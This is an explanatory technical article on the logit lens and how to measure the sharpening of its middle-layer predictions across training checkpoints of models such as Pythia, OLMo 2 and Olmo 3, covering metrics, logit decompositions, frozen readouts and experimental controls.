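# Tracking Logit Lens Predictions Across Training Checkpoints

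## The logit lens and training checkpoints

The logit lens is a technique for reading a language model's prediction partway through its computation. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It works through a sequence of layers, and ordinarily only the last layer's output becomes a prediction. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's output, which gives a ranking of possible next pieces of text at that layer. Researchers can repeat the measurement on checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights from successive points in training, to see when in training a prediction first appears in the middle layers, and at what depth.

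### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in the first logit lens experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first looks up a vector for each input token. In the largest version of GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers, and it keeps that length through all 48 layers.

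Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which moves information between token positions. The rest comes from a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write out what this adds up to. If h_0 is the starting vector at some position and u_1, u_2 and so on are the updates from each layer, then the vector after layer k is

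h_k = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_k

This vector is the hidden state at layer k, and the running sum as a whole is the residual stream. Layers only add to the stream, so a layer can cancel something an earlier layer added only by adding the negative of it.

After the last layer, L, two operations turn the hidden state into scores. The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. Then the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token, takes the dot product of each row with the normalised vector to give that token's score, called its logit. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a three-token vocabulary with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so a logit means little except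 in comparison with the others.

### The formula

The running sum makes the logit lens easy to derive. For any middle layer k, the model's real output is

logits = W_U norm(h_k + u_(k+1) + … + u_L)

Setting every update after layer k to zero leaves

LogitLens(h_k) = W_U norm(h_k)

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation. The logit lens has no parameters of its own and needs no training. It shows what the model would output if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

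Published versions of the logit lens differ slightly. Barez and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their formula, and the original experiments applied it without its learned rescaling of individual coordinates. These differences can change the numbers, so it helps to know which version each study used before comparing their values.

Ordinary training scores only the model's final output, so the logit lens need not give sensible results in the middle layers. Because its middle-layer readout is poor on some model families, Belrose and colleagues added a learned correction for each layer, called the tuned lens.

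### What the lens showed in GPT-2

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using the largest GPT-2 and, as the main test passage, part of the abstract of the paper on GPT-3. The readouts made sense surprisingly often. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and after those better guesses that the later layers refined. Where the text read "GPT-3, an aut", one of the intermediate guesses was "oreceptor", before the model settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" a middle layer favoured "million", and the final output was a comma. (The right answer was "billion", so the lens was following the model's prediction here, mistakes included.)

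The top prediction is a crude summary, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final prediction at each layer. It usually ranked near the top of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by the middle of the network.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into logits, so a readout before the first layer returns roughly the input token. The odder finding was that readouts from the next few layers almost never resembled the input, though one might expect a gradual shift from input to output. After a single layer, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final prediction than to the input token, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

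The initial interpretation, that GPT-2 immediately discards its input, was too strong. An addendum to the post softened it after two commenters suggested measuring distance from the input as well as from the output. The jump after the first layer was much smaller when measured from the input. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,000.

A logit lens reading covers one layer at one position, so when a token scores low there, the model may still hold the relevant information elsewhere or in another form. In one example from the post, the prompt mentions plasma as a state of matter, then starts a second sentence with the same wording and stops just before the word "plasma" would recur. GPT-2 predicts the word correctly, but the token ranks first only in the last few layers. The information needed for the copy was in the network long before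 that, at the position of the first "plasma", where the early layers preserved the token unusually well.

The post points out that one could build a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes while every layer rotates its vectors in some arbitrary way. All the information would survive, but the lens would return meaningless predictions. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 is not like this. Layers add to a running sum, so leaving the vector's coordinates alone is the easy default, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. This explanation is plausible, but nostalgebraist claimed no more than that and noted that it fits badly with the abrupt change after the first layer. Whatever the explanation, the rotated model shows that what a network computes is a separate question from whether the unembedding can read it.

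### Checkpoints and the models that provide them

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each computed from one batch of text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights after a particular step. Anyone with the checkpoints can run an old version of the model on a new prompt, or resume training from it. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes a team that resumed training from several stages, inserted new facts roughly every 100 steps, and watched the model's confidence in each fact jump after exposure and then fade.

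Many developers publish only a model's final weights. The releases that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls fully open also include the training data and code, and several include intermediate checkpoints. Three model families are most relevant to tracking logit lens predictions across training.

Pythia was the first suite of its kind. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million parameters and 6 layers to 12 billion parameters and 36 layers. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a deduplicated copy. They saved the weights at initialisation, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model. They also published tools that reconstruct the exact batch of text used at any training step. Unlike GPT-2, Pythia has separate embedding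 and unembedding matrices, so applying the logit lens before the first layer does not necessarily return the input token.

The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. For the first generation, *OLMo* (2024) reports more than 500 checkpoints per model, at intervals of 1,000 steps. According to Ai2's code repository, *OLMo*, OLMo 2 has checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, but the actual spacing is less regular. In *Stage clarifications*, the user Neelectric listed the 7-billion-parameter model's checkpoints and found several apparent gaps, as well as some extra early checkpoints at steps such as 150 and 600. An Ai2 employee replied that there was no strict rule. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports 267 checkpoints for the OLMo 2 model it examines, fewer than saving every 1,000 steps would produce for the 1B, 7B or 13B version.

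Ai2 later reran the start of the 1B model's training to provide a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps. The rerun and the original have checkpoints at the same step only every 10,000 steps. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* warns that the two runs share starting weights but are not identical, because large training runs are not perfectly repeatable. A curve with early points from the rerun and later points from the original therefore joins two slightly different models.

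Olmo 3 is the newest of the three. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all the intermediate checkpoints of a 7B and a 32B model. They trained the base models in three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that include very long documents. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) selected first-stage checkpoints, all at multiples of 1,000 steps except the last, at step 1,413,814. For the 32B model, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) puts the end of the first stage at step 656,000.

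A step is not a fixed amount of training, because batch sizes differ:

| Model | Steps in first or only stage | Tokens per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 143,000 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1,907,359 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo 2 7B | 928,646 | 4.2 billion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 596,057 | 8.4 billion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1,413,814 | 4.2 billion |
| Olmo 3 32B | 656,000 | 8.4 billion |

It is therefore safer to compare models by tokens than by steps. A released final model may also not be a checkpoint from a single training run. For the second stage of OLMo 2 7B, Ai2 trained three separate continuations from the same checkpoint, each with its own data order, and averaged their weights to produce the final model. A line from the last first-stage checkpoint to the final model therefore does not follow any actual training run.

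The spacing between checkpoints limits what a study can detect. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens, so they are tens of billions of tokens apart. That may suit the skills it tests, but it would be too coarse for the persona vectors that Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues tracked in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). These are directions in the residual stream that make a model's text more evil or more sycophantic when added to its hidden states. In Olmo 3 7B, the vector for evil had reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, roughly the third checkpoint on a 1,000-step grid. Pythia's ten extra checkpoints fall earlier still, within roughly the first billion tokens.

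### Two directions of change

Applying the logit lens to each checkpoint produces a grid of predictions for each prompt, with layers on one axis and training steps on the other. The two axes are easy to confuse, partly because people use "early" and "late" for both.

Moving across layers means following one forward pass, a single run of a model with fixed weights. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model that receives the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rank first at the final layer. Moving across training means keeping the prompt and layer fixed and changing the checkpoint, for example to find the training step at which C first entered the top 20 at layer 6. Comparing layers shows how far the computation has progressed at a given depth, while comparing checkpoints shows a difference between two sets of weights. That difference takes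 some care to quantify (see "How to measure sharpening across layers and checkpoints").

Comparing layers also differs mathematically from comparing checkpoints. Within one forward pass, the state at layer 7 is the state at layer 6 plus an update, and the logit lens applies the same W_U to both. The states at two checkpoints have no such relation, because training has changed every layer below the one under study. Training has also changed the final normalisation and the unembedding, which the lens uses to turn a state into a prediction.

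In the persona study, Moskvoretskii and colleagues took their vectors from the same layer at 17 checkpoints. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle), but adding them to the fully post-trained model still steered its behaviour. Some of the difference may be noise, because the method needs fluent text and models produce little of it very early in training. Still, the result suggests that a vector can change direction considerably during training and keep its function.

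### What a rise at one layer can mean

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and between two checkpoints the logit of "Paris" at some middle layer goes up. Write n for the normalised hidden state at the earlier checkpoint and w for the row of W_U that belongs to "Paris", with n′ and w′ for the later ones. The change in the logit splits exactly into two parts:

w′·n′ − w·n = w·(n′ − n) + (w′ − w)·n′

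The change in a token's logit between two checkpoints has two parts. The first comes from the change in the hidden state, scored with the old unembedding, and the second comes from the change in the unembedding. For example, suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) at both checkpoints while the unembedding row for "Paris" moves from (0, 1) to (3, 0). The logit for "Paris" rises from 0 to 3, although the layers up to that point produce the same hidden state as before.

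A large first part would also be ambiguous. The hidden state can change because the lower layers now compute an answer they could not compute before, or because they encode an old answer along a new direction that happens to line up with the unembedding. The rotated GPT-2 in nostalgebraist's thought experiment is the extreme case. A checkpoint halfway through undoing such a rotation would show a sharper prediction without any new computation.

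The standard causal test is activation patching. The experimenter copies a hidden state from a run on one input and substitutes it for the corresponding state in a run on a different input. If the output shifts towards the first input's answer, the later layers use information in that state, which a lens reading alone cannot establish. If patching already had this effect at the earlier checkpoint, when the lens showed nothing, the model was using the information before the unembedding could decode it at that layer.

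When a middle layer begins to favour a concept's token during training, the model may have begun to compute something new, or something it already computed may have become readable through the logit lens.

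## How to measure sharpening across layers and checkpoints

Sharpening means that the logit lens at a fixed layer favours a chosen token over named alternatives more strongly at a later checkpoint than at an earlier one. Measuring it requires choosing prompts, a target token, alternatives, checkpoints and a metric for how strongly the lens favours the target. A poor choice of any of these can produce a rising curve on its own, so it is safest to settle them all before looking at results.

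### Prompts, targets and alternatives

The easiest target is an answer that fits in one token. For "The capital of France is", the target is the token for "Paris" with a leading space, which is a separate vocabulary entry from "Paris" without one. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied how the unembedding develops during training and used only single-token answers.

Many concepts take more than one token or have more than one name. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *Copy First, Translate Later*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens, and applied the logit lens to word translation at all 200 checkpoints. Each prompt gave five translated word pairs, then a new word to translate, such as "dance" into German. Both "Tanz" and "tanzen" counted as correct, and they kept whichever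 accepted word scored highest at the final layer.

For words of several tokens, Körner and colleagues used teacher forcing. They read the log probability of the first token, appended that token to the prompt, read the log probability of the second, and so on, then divided the sum by the number of tokens. They acknowledge that this division does not make long and short words fully comparable. If the first token of a two-token word has probability 0.01 and the second, given the first, has 0.99, the word scores about the same as a one-token word with probability 0.1. The second token raises the score this much because the word's spelling makes it easy to predict from the first.

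A longer synonym list gives the model more ways to be right, so the model looks stronger in languages with better lists. If the researcher picks the best synonym afresh at every checkpoint, the curve can also track different words at different checkpoints.

The choice of alternative tokens determines what the measurement tests. Comparing "Paris" with "London" tests whether the lens favours the right city, while comparing "Paris" with "the" mostly tests whether it favours a city name. Körner and colleagues compared each translation with the untranslated source word, because copying was the model's most common error. In 4.4% of their word pairs the two were identical, so the comparison measured nothing. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models to count letters in words and compared the correct count with the average of the two most likely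 wrong ones. Row length also matters, because a token with a longer row in the unembedding gets larger logits from the same hidden state. For one analysis, He and colleagues kept only pairs of answers whose rows differed in length by less than a factor of about 1.65.

### Filling the grid

Researchers have spaced their checkpoints differently. He and colleagues used 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them before step 10,000. For Olmo 3, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* doubles the step number each time, from 1,000 to 1,024,000, and adds a cluster near the end of the first stage. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) spreads 100 checkpoints evenly over pretraining, about 14,000 steps apart. Even spacing works well for facts that a model picks up throughout training, but poorly for early changes such as the reorganisation of Pythia's unembedding, which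 He and colleagues found was greatest between steps 512 and 1,600.

The researcher runs every checkpoint on the same tokens and records the hidden state after each layer at one fixed position, normally the last token of the prompt. They then apply each checkpoint's own final normalisation and unembedding to its hidden states. Each cell in the resulting grid of layers and checkpoints can hold the top token and one number, as in the usual logit lens heatmaps that *PatchLens* (2026) describes.

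The last layer's readout must match the model's real output, so comparing the two is a simple check on the code. Mismatches often occur because some software returns the last hidden state already normalised, and code that treats all layers alike normalises it again. The recording point within a layer should also stay the same. Datta and colleagues read the residual stream both before the attention step and before the multi-layer perceptron, and the two readings for "layer 12" can differ.

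The fixed-position rule does not hold for chat models. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* follows models past pretraining into post-training, and it wraps each prompt for the post-trained models in the model's chat template. Any change between the pretrained and post-trained models therefore reflects both the new weights and the added template text.

### Comparing the measures

A three-token vocabulary is enough to show how the measures differ. Suppose the logits for "Paris", "London" and "the" at some middle layer are (1, 1, 2) at checkpoint A, (2, 1, 2) at B and (4, 1, 2) at C.

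| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Rank of "Paris" | tied second | tied first | first |
| Logit of "Paris" minus "London" | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Logit of "Paris" minus "the" | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.52 |

The probability of "Paris" doubles twice, although its logit rises by 1 the first time and 2 the second. "Paris" first ranks above "London" at B but does not become the top token in the whole vocabulary until C. Entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all tokens, measures how widely the probability is spread, regardless of which tokens are favored. It rises slightly between A and B even though the probability of "Paris" doubles, because the distribution at A was concentrated on "the".

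*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares most of these measures, and its advice also applies to the logit lens. In one example, GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The answer's rank jumps around layer 15, when its logit passes those of the last competing tokens, but barely reflects other changes in the logits. Its probability rises sharply around layer 17, although the logits change only modestly there, and then levels off. Raising a token's logit by 2 can add 1 percentage point to its probability or 40, depending on the starting probability.

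Probability hardly changes near certainty, even when the logits change a lot. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed, while the log probability rises by only 0.01. A researcher who plots probability could conclude that learning had stopped when the logits were still rising steeply.

When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they also point out that it can rise just because the alternative's logit fell. If the logits for "Paris", "London" and a third token go from (1, 1, 2) to (1, −1, 2), "Paris" gains 2 on "London", but its probability only rises from 0.21 to 0.26. For this reason, it is worth storing the separate logits, measured relative to the vocabulary average because a raw logit has no natural zero.

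Choosing between probability and logit difference as the metric can change a study's conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and scored the same kind of experiment with both metrics. The last token of the subject looked far more important with probability than with logit difference.

Beating one alternative is also a much weaker result than being the top prediction across the whole vocabulary. At the final checkpoint of Pythia 6.9B, He and colleagues found that the correct verb beat the wrong form in 75% of one set of sentences with relative clauses but was never the model's top prediction. On a set of antonym prompts, the correct word always beat its alternative but again was never the top prediction. On capital cities, the correct answer always beat its alternative and was the top prediction 96% of the time.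 A rising "Paris" minus "London" curve therefore doesn't show whether "Paris" is the model's top prediction.

With many prompts, we need to average the measures across them. *CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to models that answer questions about video, and reported two averages at each layer: how often the top token belonged to the target set, and the mean probability of the target. Reporting both helps because a few very confident cases can raise the mean probability without making the correct answer the top token more often.

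Averaging over layers is riskier because it hides the depth at which a result appears. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a small transformer on chained arithmetic, with six extra positions where it could compute before answering. At those positions, the logit lens gave the intermediate result a mean probability between 0.36 and 0.71, averaged over all layers and test inputs. This average also doesn't show whether the model uses the result. When Liang and Pan corrupted an input needed for the intermediate result, patching in correct hidden states often restored the answer at the first extra positions but never at the later ones, where the result was still readable.

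### When every prediction becomes more confident

If the logits for "Paris", "London" and "the" double from (2, 1, 1.5) to (4, 2, 3), the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.51 to 0.67 and entropy falls from 1.02 to 0.83, while the ranking stays the same. These changes come from scaling all the logits equally, not from anything specific to "Paris". The logit difference does not correct for this scaling, because the gap between "Paris" and "London" also doubles, from 1 to 2.

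Whether a model can produce such a change depends on the final normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write out the common version, called LayerNorm. For a hidden state h it computes

z = (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h)

and then returns γ ⊙ z + β. Here γ is a learned gain for each coordinate, β is a learned bias, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If training doubles the length of h and leaves its direction alone, the numerator and the denominator both double and z does not change. A longer hidden state therefore cannot sharpen the readout just by being longer. Doubling the unembedding, though, doubles every logit, because it acts after the division. Doubling γ and β does the same.

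Looking at the unembedding alone can mislead, because the logits depend on its product with the final gain. He and colleagues point out that one can double a coordinate's gain and bias, halve the matching column of the unembedding, and leave every logit unchanged. Something like this trade happened in small models they trained. When they raised the unembedding's learning rate sixteenfold, its rows were about twice as long by the end of training, and the final gain was smaller.

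The normalisation can also lower a model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer of several models that write large vectors in directions the unembedding maps almost to zero. These vectors add little to any logit directly, but they increase the standard deviation of h, so the division shrinks everything else and moves all the logits closer together with little change in their order. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found the same neurons in versions of GPT-2 with LayerNorm removed, where they can no longer affect the output this way. A middle-layer readout comes before the last layer's neurons, but the same arithmetic applies at any depth. If a middle layer writes less into those directions at a later checkpoint, its lens readings all become more confident.

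One way to correct for scale is to subtract the mean logit over the vocabulary from the target's logit, then divide by the standard deviation over the vocabulary. In the doubling example, "Paris" scores 1.22 both times. At checkpoints A, B and C it scores −0.71, 0.71 and 1.34, so that rise remains after the correction. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports logits alongside probabilities, a simpler precaution that helps to separate a change in the tokens of interest from a trend across the vocabulary.

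### Stronger at one layer, or at an earlier layer

A prediction can also become readable at an earlier layer. To detect this, Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, recorded the layer where the correct token first ranked highest for each question and the layer from which it stayed highest. The gap between these layers was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt. Both layers are needed because, as *PatchLens* notes, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10.

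A related measure, prediction depth, is the layer after which the top prediction stops changing, whether or not it is correct. The equivalent measure across training is the iteration learned, the step after which the model's final answer to an example stops changing.

The invented figures below show the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of its strongest competitor, at an early checkpoint and in two possible versions of a later checkpoint.

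| Layer | Early checkpoint | Later, stronger | Later, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| 12 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Layer 16 alone shows the same rise from 1 to 2 in both versions. In the "stronger" column, "Paris" still takes the lead at layer 16 and does worse at layer 12 than before. In the "shifted" column, it takes the lead at layer 12, and confidence at the final layer has not increased.

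Doubling the unembedding would also produce exactly the "stronger" column, since the lens applies the same unembedding at every layer. Doubling a margin doesn't change its sign, so the layer where a token first leads stays the same, but the layer where it first passes a fixed probability, such as 0.5, can change. The first lead is therefore a better measure of depth than a probability threshold, though it is still a threshold. If every margin in the early column rose by 1.5, layer 12 would cross zero too, even though the computation had not shifted to any particular layer, so the whole column is more informative than the crossing point.

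At each checkpoint, Körner and colleagues took the log probability of the translation minus that of the source word at every layer, and calculated how much this margin changed from each layer to the next. A few steps favoured copying the source word, chiefly those from layer 7 to 8 and from layer 12 to 13. These steps formed early in training and stayed in place. As training continued, translation gained a little at most layers, and the preference for translating in that model grew mainly through these small gains across layers.

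### Splitting the change into readout and state

The earlier split of the "Paris" logit had two parts, and it counted the joint effect of changes in the state and the readout as part of the readout's contribution. He et al. separate out this joint effect.

As before, w is the row of the unembedding for "Paris". With LayerNorm, its logit is

w·(γ ⊙ z + β) = u·z + w·β, where u = γ ⊙ w

The vector u is the token's readout direction with the gain included, which removes the ambiguity over how a model divides scale between the gain and the unembedding. The term w·β does not depend on the prompt or the layer, so any change in it belongs to the readout. (Some normalisations have no β, and the term disappears.) Writing 1 and 2 for the earlier and later checkpoint, the rest of the change is

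u2·z2 − u1·z1 = (u2 − u1)·z1 + u1·(z2 − z1) + (u2 − u1)·(z2 − z1)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because every product except u2·z2 and −u1·z1 cancels. The three terms are, in order, the effect of moving only the readout, the effect of moving only the state, and their interaction. He et al. write the equation for the last layer, but the algebra holds at any layer.

The interaction can be the largest term. Suppose the readout u goes from (1, 0) to (1, 3) while the state z goes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The logit rises from 1 to 3. Moving the readout alone would have changed nothing, and moving the state alone would have lowered the logit by 0.4. The interaction contributes the remaining 2.4, and crediting it to either the readout or the state would be arbitrary, because the state moved toward the second coordinate while the readout's weight on that coordinate grew.

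It is better to split the logit difference between two tokens, such as "Paris" and "London", than a single logit. This means using the unembedding row u for "Paris" minus the row for "London". Training can add the same vector to every unembedding row, which shifts all logits equally and changes no prediction. He et al. found that the average row grows during training. That growth would appear as a readout effect in the split of a single logit, but it cancels in the difference.

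Even a change that comes entirely from the state term does not prove that the lower layers compute anything new. They may only have re-encoded an answer they already computed, along the direction that the readout already used for "Paris".

### Reading every checkpoint with one unembedding

A quicker test is to freeze the readout by applying one unembedding, usually the final one, to the hidden states of every checkpoint. Freezing the gain and bias too keeps u fixed, so any change in the curve must come from z.

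He and colleagues tried a version of this on the last layer, keeping each checkpoint's own normalisation and swapping only the unembedding. At step 1,000, Pythia 1B ranked "is" above "are" as the continuation of "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the final checkpoint's unembedding to the same hidden state reversed the order, correctly putting "are" first. Over 320 such prompts, the swap raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. This suggests but does not establish that the hidden state at step 1,000 already contained the answer and the unembedding could not yet read it out.

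A further check complicates that reading. The researchers used orthogonal Procrustes alignment to rotate the final unembedding so that it matched the step-1,000 unembedding as closely as possible. If the two differed mainly by a rotation of coordinates, this should have helped, but accuracy fell to 0.566, not far above chance. The improvement had therefore depended on the final unembedding's particular coordinates. The result still does not rule out a lagging readout, because one rotation fitted to some 50,000 rows may fit the few verbs in the test poorly.

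A two-dimensional example shows how a frozen readout can mislead. Suppose the readout direction for "Paris" and the hidden state are both (1, 0) at an early checkpoint, and training rotates both to (0, 1). Each checkpoint's own lens gives a logit of 1, so the prediction hasn't changed. But using the final readout at both checkpoints makes the logit rise from 0 to 1, as if the concept had emerged, while using the early readout makes it fall from 1 to 0, as if the concept had vanished. In the three-term split, the readout and the state contribute −1 each and the interaction contributes +2. Large terms that cancel like this suggest that the coordinates have moved.

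The choice of frozen checkpoint also matters. He et al. applied unembeddings from throughout training to step-256 states of Pythia 1B, using Wikipedia text in nine languages. Overall, the step-1,000 unembedding worked best, lowering the prediction loss by 1.50 nats per token. On English alone, it raised the loss by 0.73 nats, and the best unembedding, from step 512, lowered the loss by only 0.05. From about step 1,000 onwards, the best unembedding for each checkpoint's states was its own or a neighbouring checkpoint's.

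A checkpoint can also be faulty. For states from step 47,000, the loss was 2.50 under the unembedding from step 102,000, 5.55 under the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 under the one from step 130,000. Freezing the unembedding from step 116,000 would have spoiled the whole comparison. Repeating the test with a few different frozen readouts takes little extra work and would catch this.

Körner and colleagues kept the final model's bottom and top blocks of layers, not just its unembedding, and inserted the middle block from each earlier checkpoint. They tested these hybrids on translation without further training. With the middle block from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through the run, the hybrid reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. This suggests that the middle layers had developed most of what translation requires well before the original model's output reflected it. Unlike a lens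 reading, a hybrid tests what later layers can use, but mismatched coordinates could again explain a failure.

Two kinds of learned readout address the mismatch more directly. One corrects each layer of a finished model (see "Models on which the logit lens misreads the middle layers"), and the other is refit from scratch at every checkpoint (see "Refitting the readout at each checkpoint").

### Controls

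The untrained model gives the baseline. Random weights can favour "Paris" over "London" on every prompt by luck, which looks like knowledge if only that pair of tokens is tested. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* compares OLMo 2 checkpoints with the untrained model for a similar purpose. Baselines can be high. He and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Pythia 6.9B to tell which of two numbers was larger, and it reached 86% accuracy before the model had been trained. The classifier had probably learned a value for each number token, since the same numbers appeared in the training and test pairs.

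Shuffling the targets across prompts tests whether the rise is specific to the correct answer. The researcher scores "Paris" on the prompt about Japan, "Tokyo" on the prompt about France, and so on. If the curves for these wrong answers rise as fast as those for the correct answers, the model has learned that a capital city comes next but may not have learned which one.

Some tokens rise in the predictions just because they are common. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia 410M that raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Earlier work that He and colleagues cite found that language models first predict from overall word frequencies and only later from context. Comparing the target with an alternative that is about as frequent in the training text controls for this. Pythia's training data is public, so these frequencies can be counted.

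A result should also hold when the prompt is reworded. Datta and colleagues used five phrasings of their letter-counting prompt and balanced the correct answers among 1, 2 and 3, so that a bias toward one number would not raise a model's accuracy. The examples in a prompt can also affect the result. Körner and colleagues never included an example where copying the source word was correct, and they warn that this may have steered the model away from copying.

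A single training run is a sample of one, no matter how many prompts are tested on it. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs to the Pythia suite, for a total of ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. It found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This suggests that broad trends will hold across seeds, but the step at which one concept sharpens at one layer is a much finer measurement and needs its own comparison across seeds.

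A sudden jump and a steady rise can look identical if the checkpoints are too far apart. On simple verb agreement, Pythia 1B scored 0.50 at step 512, 0.80 at step 1,000 and 1.00 at step 2,000. Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.80 could have taken 400 steps or 10. Resuming training from step 512 and saving checkpoints more often would show which.

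## Models on which the logit lens misreads the middle layers

Comparing checkpoints with the logit lens makes sense only if the lens gives usable readings in the middle layers, and on several fully trained models it doesn't. Belrose and colleagues ran it on EleutherAI's 32-layer GPT-Neo 2.7B, using a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. No interpretable prediction appeared before layer 21.

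That was already an improved version of the lens. In 2021 nostalgebraist had found that the plain one extracts little from the GPT-Neo family, and had added the model's last layer to the readout:

W_U norm(h_k + F_L(h_k))

Here F_L(h_k) is the update that the last layer computes when it receives the state from layer k directly.

The logit lens fails in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top prediction is often the input token. After "The capital of France is", the lens would tend to return "is" at such a layer. It can give this token a very high probability, so high probability doesn't guarantee a sensible reading. On a task where the right answer repeats the last token of the prompt, this fault would look like an early correct prediction.

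### Shared input and output matrices

Weight tying, the use of one matrix as both embedding and unembedding, may be one cause of the misreading. GPT-Neo 2.7B ties its weights, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes tying as standard in the GPT-2 family and OPT. In a tied model, the lens returns roughly the input token before the first layer, and that token remains the top prediction until the layers have added enough to the residual stream to displace it.

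But GPT-2 also ties its input and output embeddings, and *interpreting GPT* found that the model's readouts almost never resembled the input after the first layer, so tying can't be the whole explanation. Much also depends on what the early layers write to the residual stream.

Tying also changes the embeddings that the early layers receive. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared a tied OLMo 1B model with an untied one and found that the tied matrix had mostly become an output matrix. After they fitted a linear map between the matrices, its average cosine similarity was 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 with that model's input matrix. They attribute this to the gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, being much larger on the output side early in training. Scaling up the input-side gradients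 reduced the effect, which supports their explanation.

At the input, even a tuned lens was further from the final prediction in the tied model (9.2 bits) than in the untied one (7.0 bits). The two models also trained on different versions of their dataset, so tying may not explain the whole gap.

Biderman and colleagues gave Pythia separate embedding and unembedding matrices because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier. Pythia differs in other ways from the GPT-3 design that GPT-Neo copies, for example in how it encodes token positions. If the logit lens works better on Pythia than on GPT-Neo, that is therefore weak evidence about the effect of tying the two matrices.

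### Why a middle layer may not fit the final readout

The logit lens replaces every update after layer k with zero. This is reasonable only if those updates average roughly zero over many inputs, which Belrose and colleagues point out need not be true. If the later layers lower the logit of "the" by 3 on every prompt, then, leaving normalisation aside, the lens at layer k overestimates that logit by 3 every time. The model's own output doesn't have this error because it includes the later updates.

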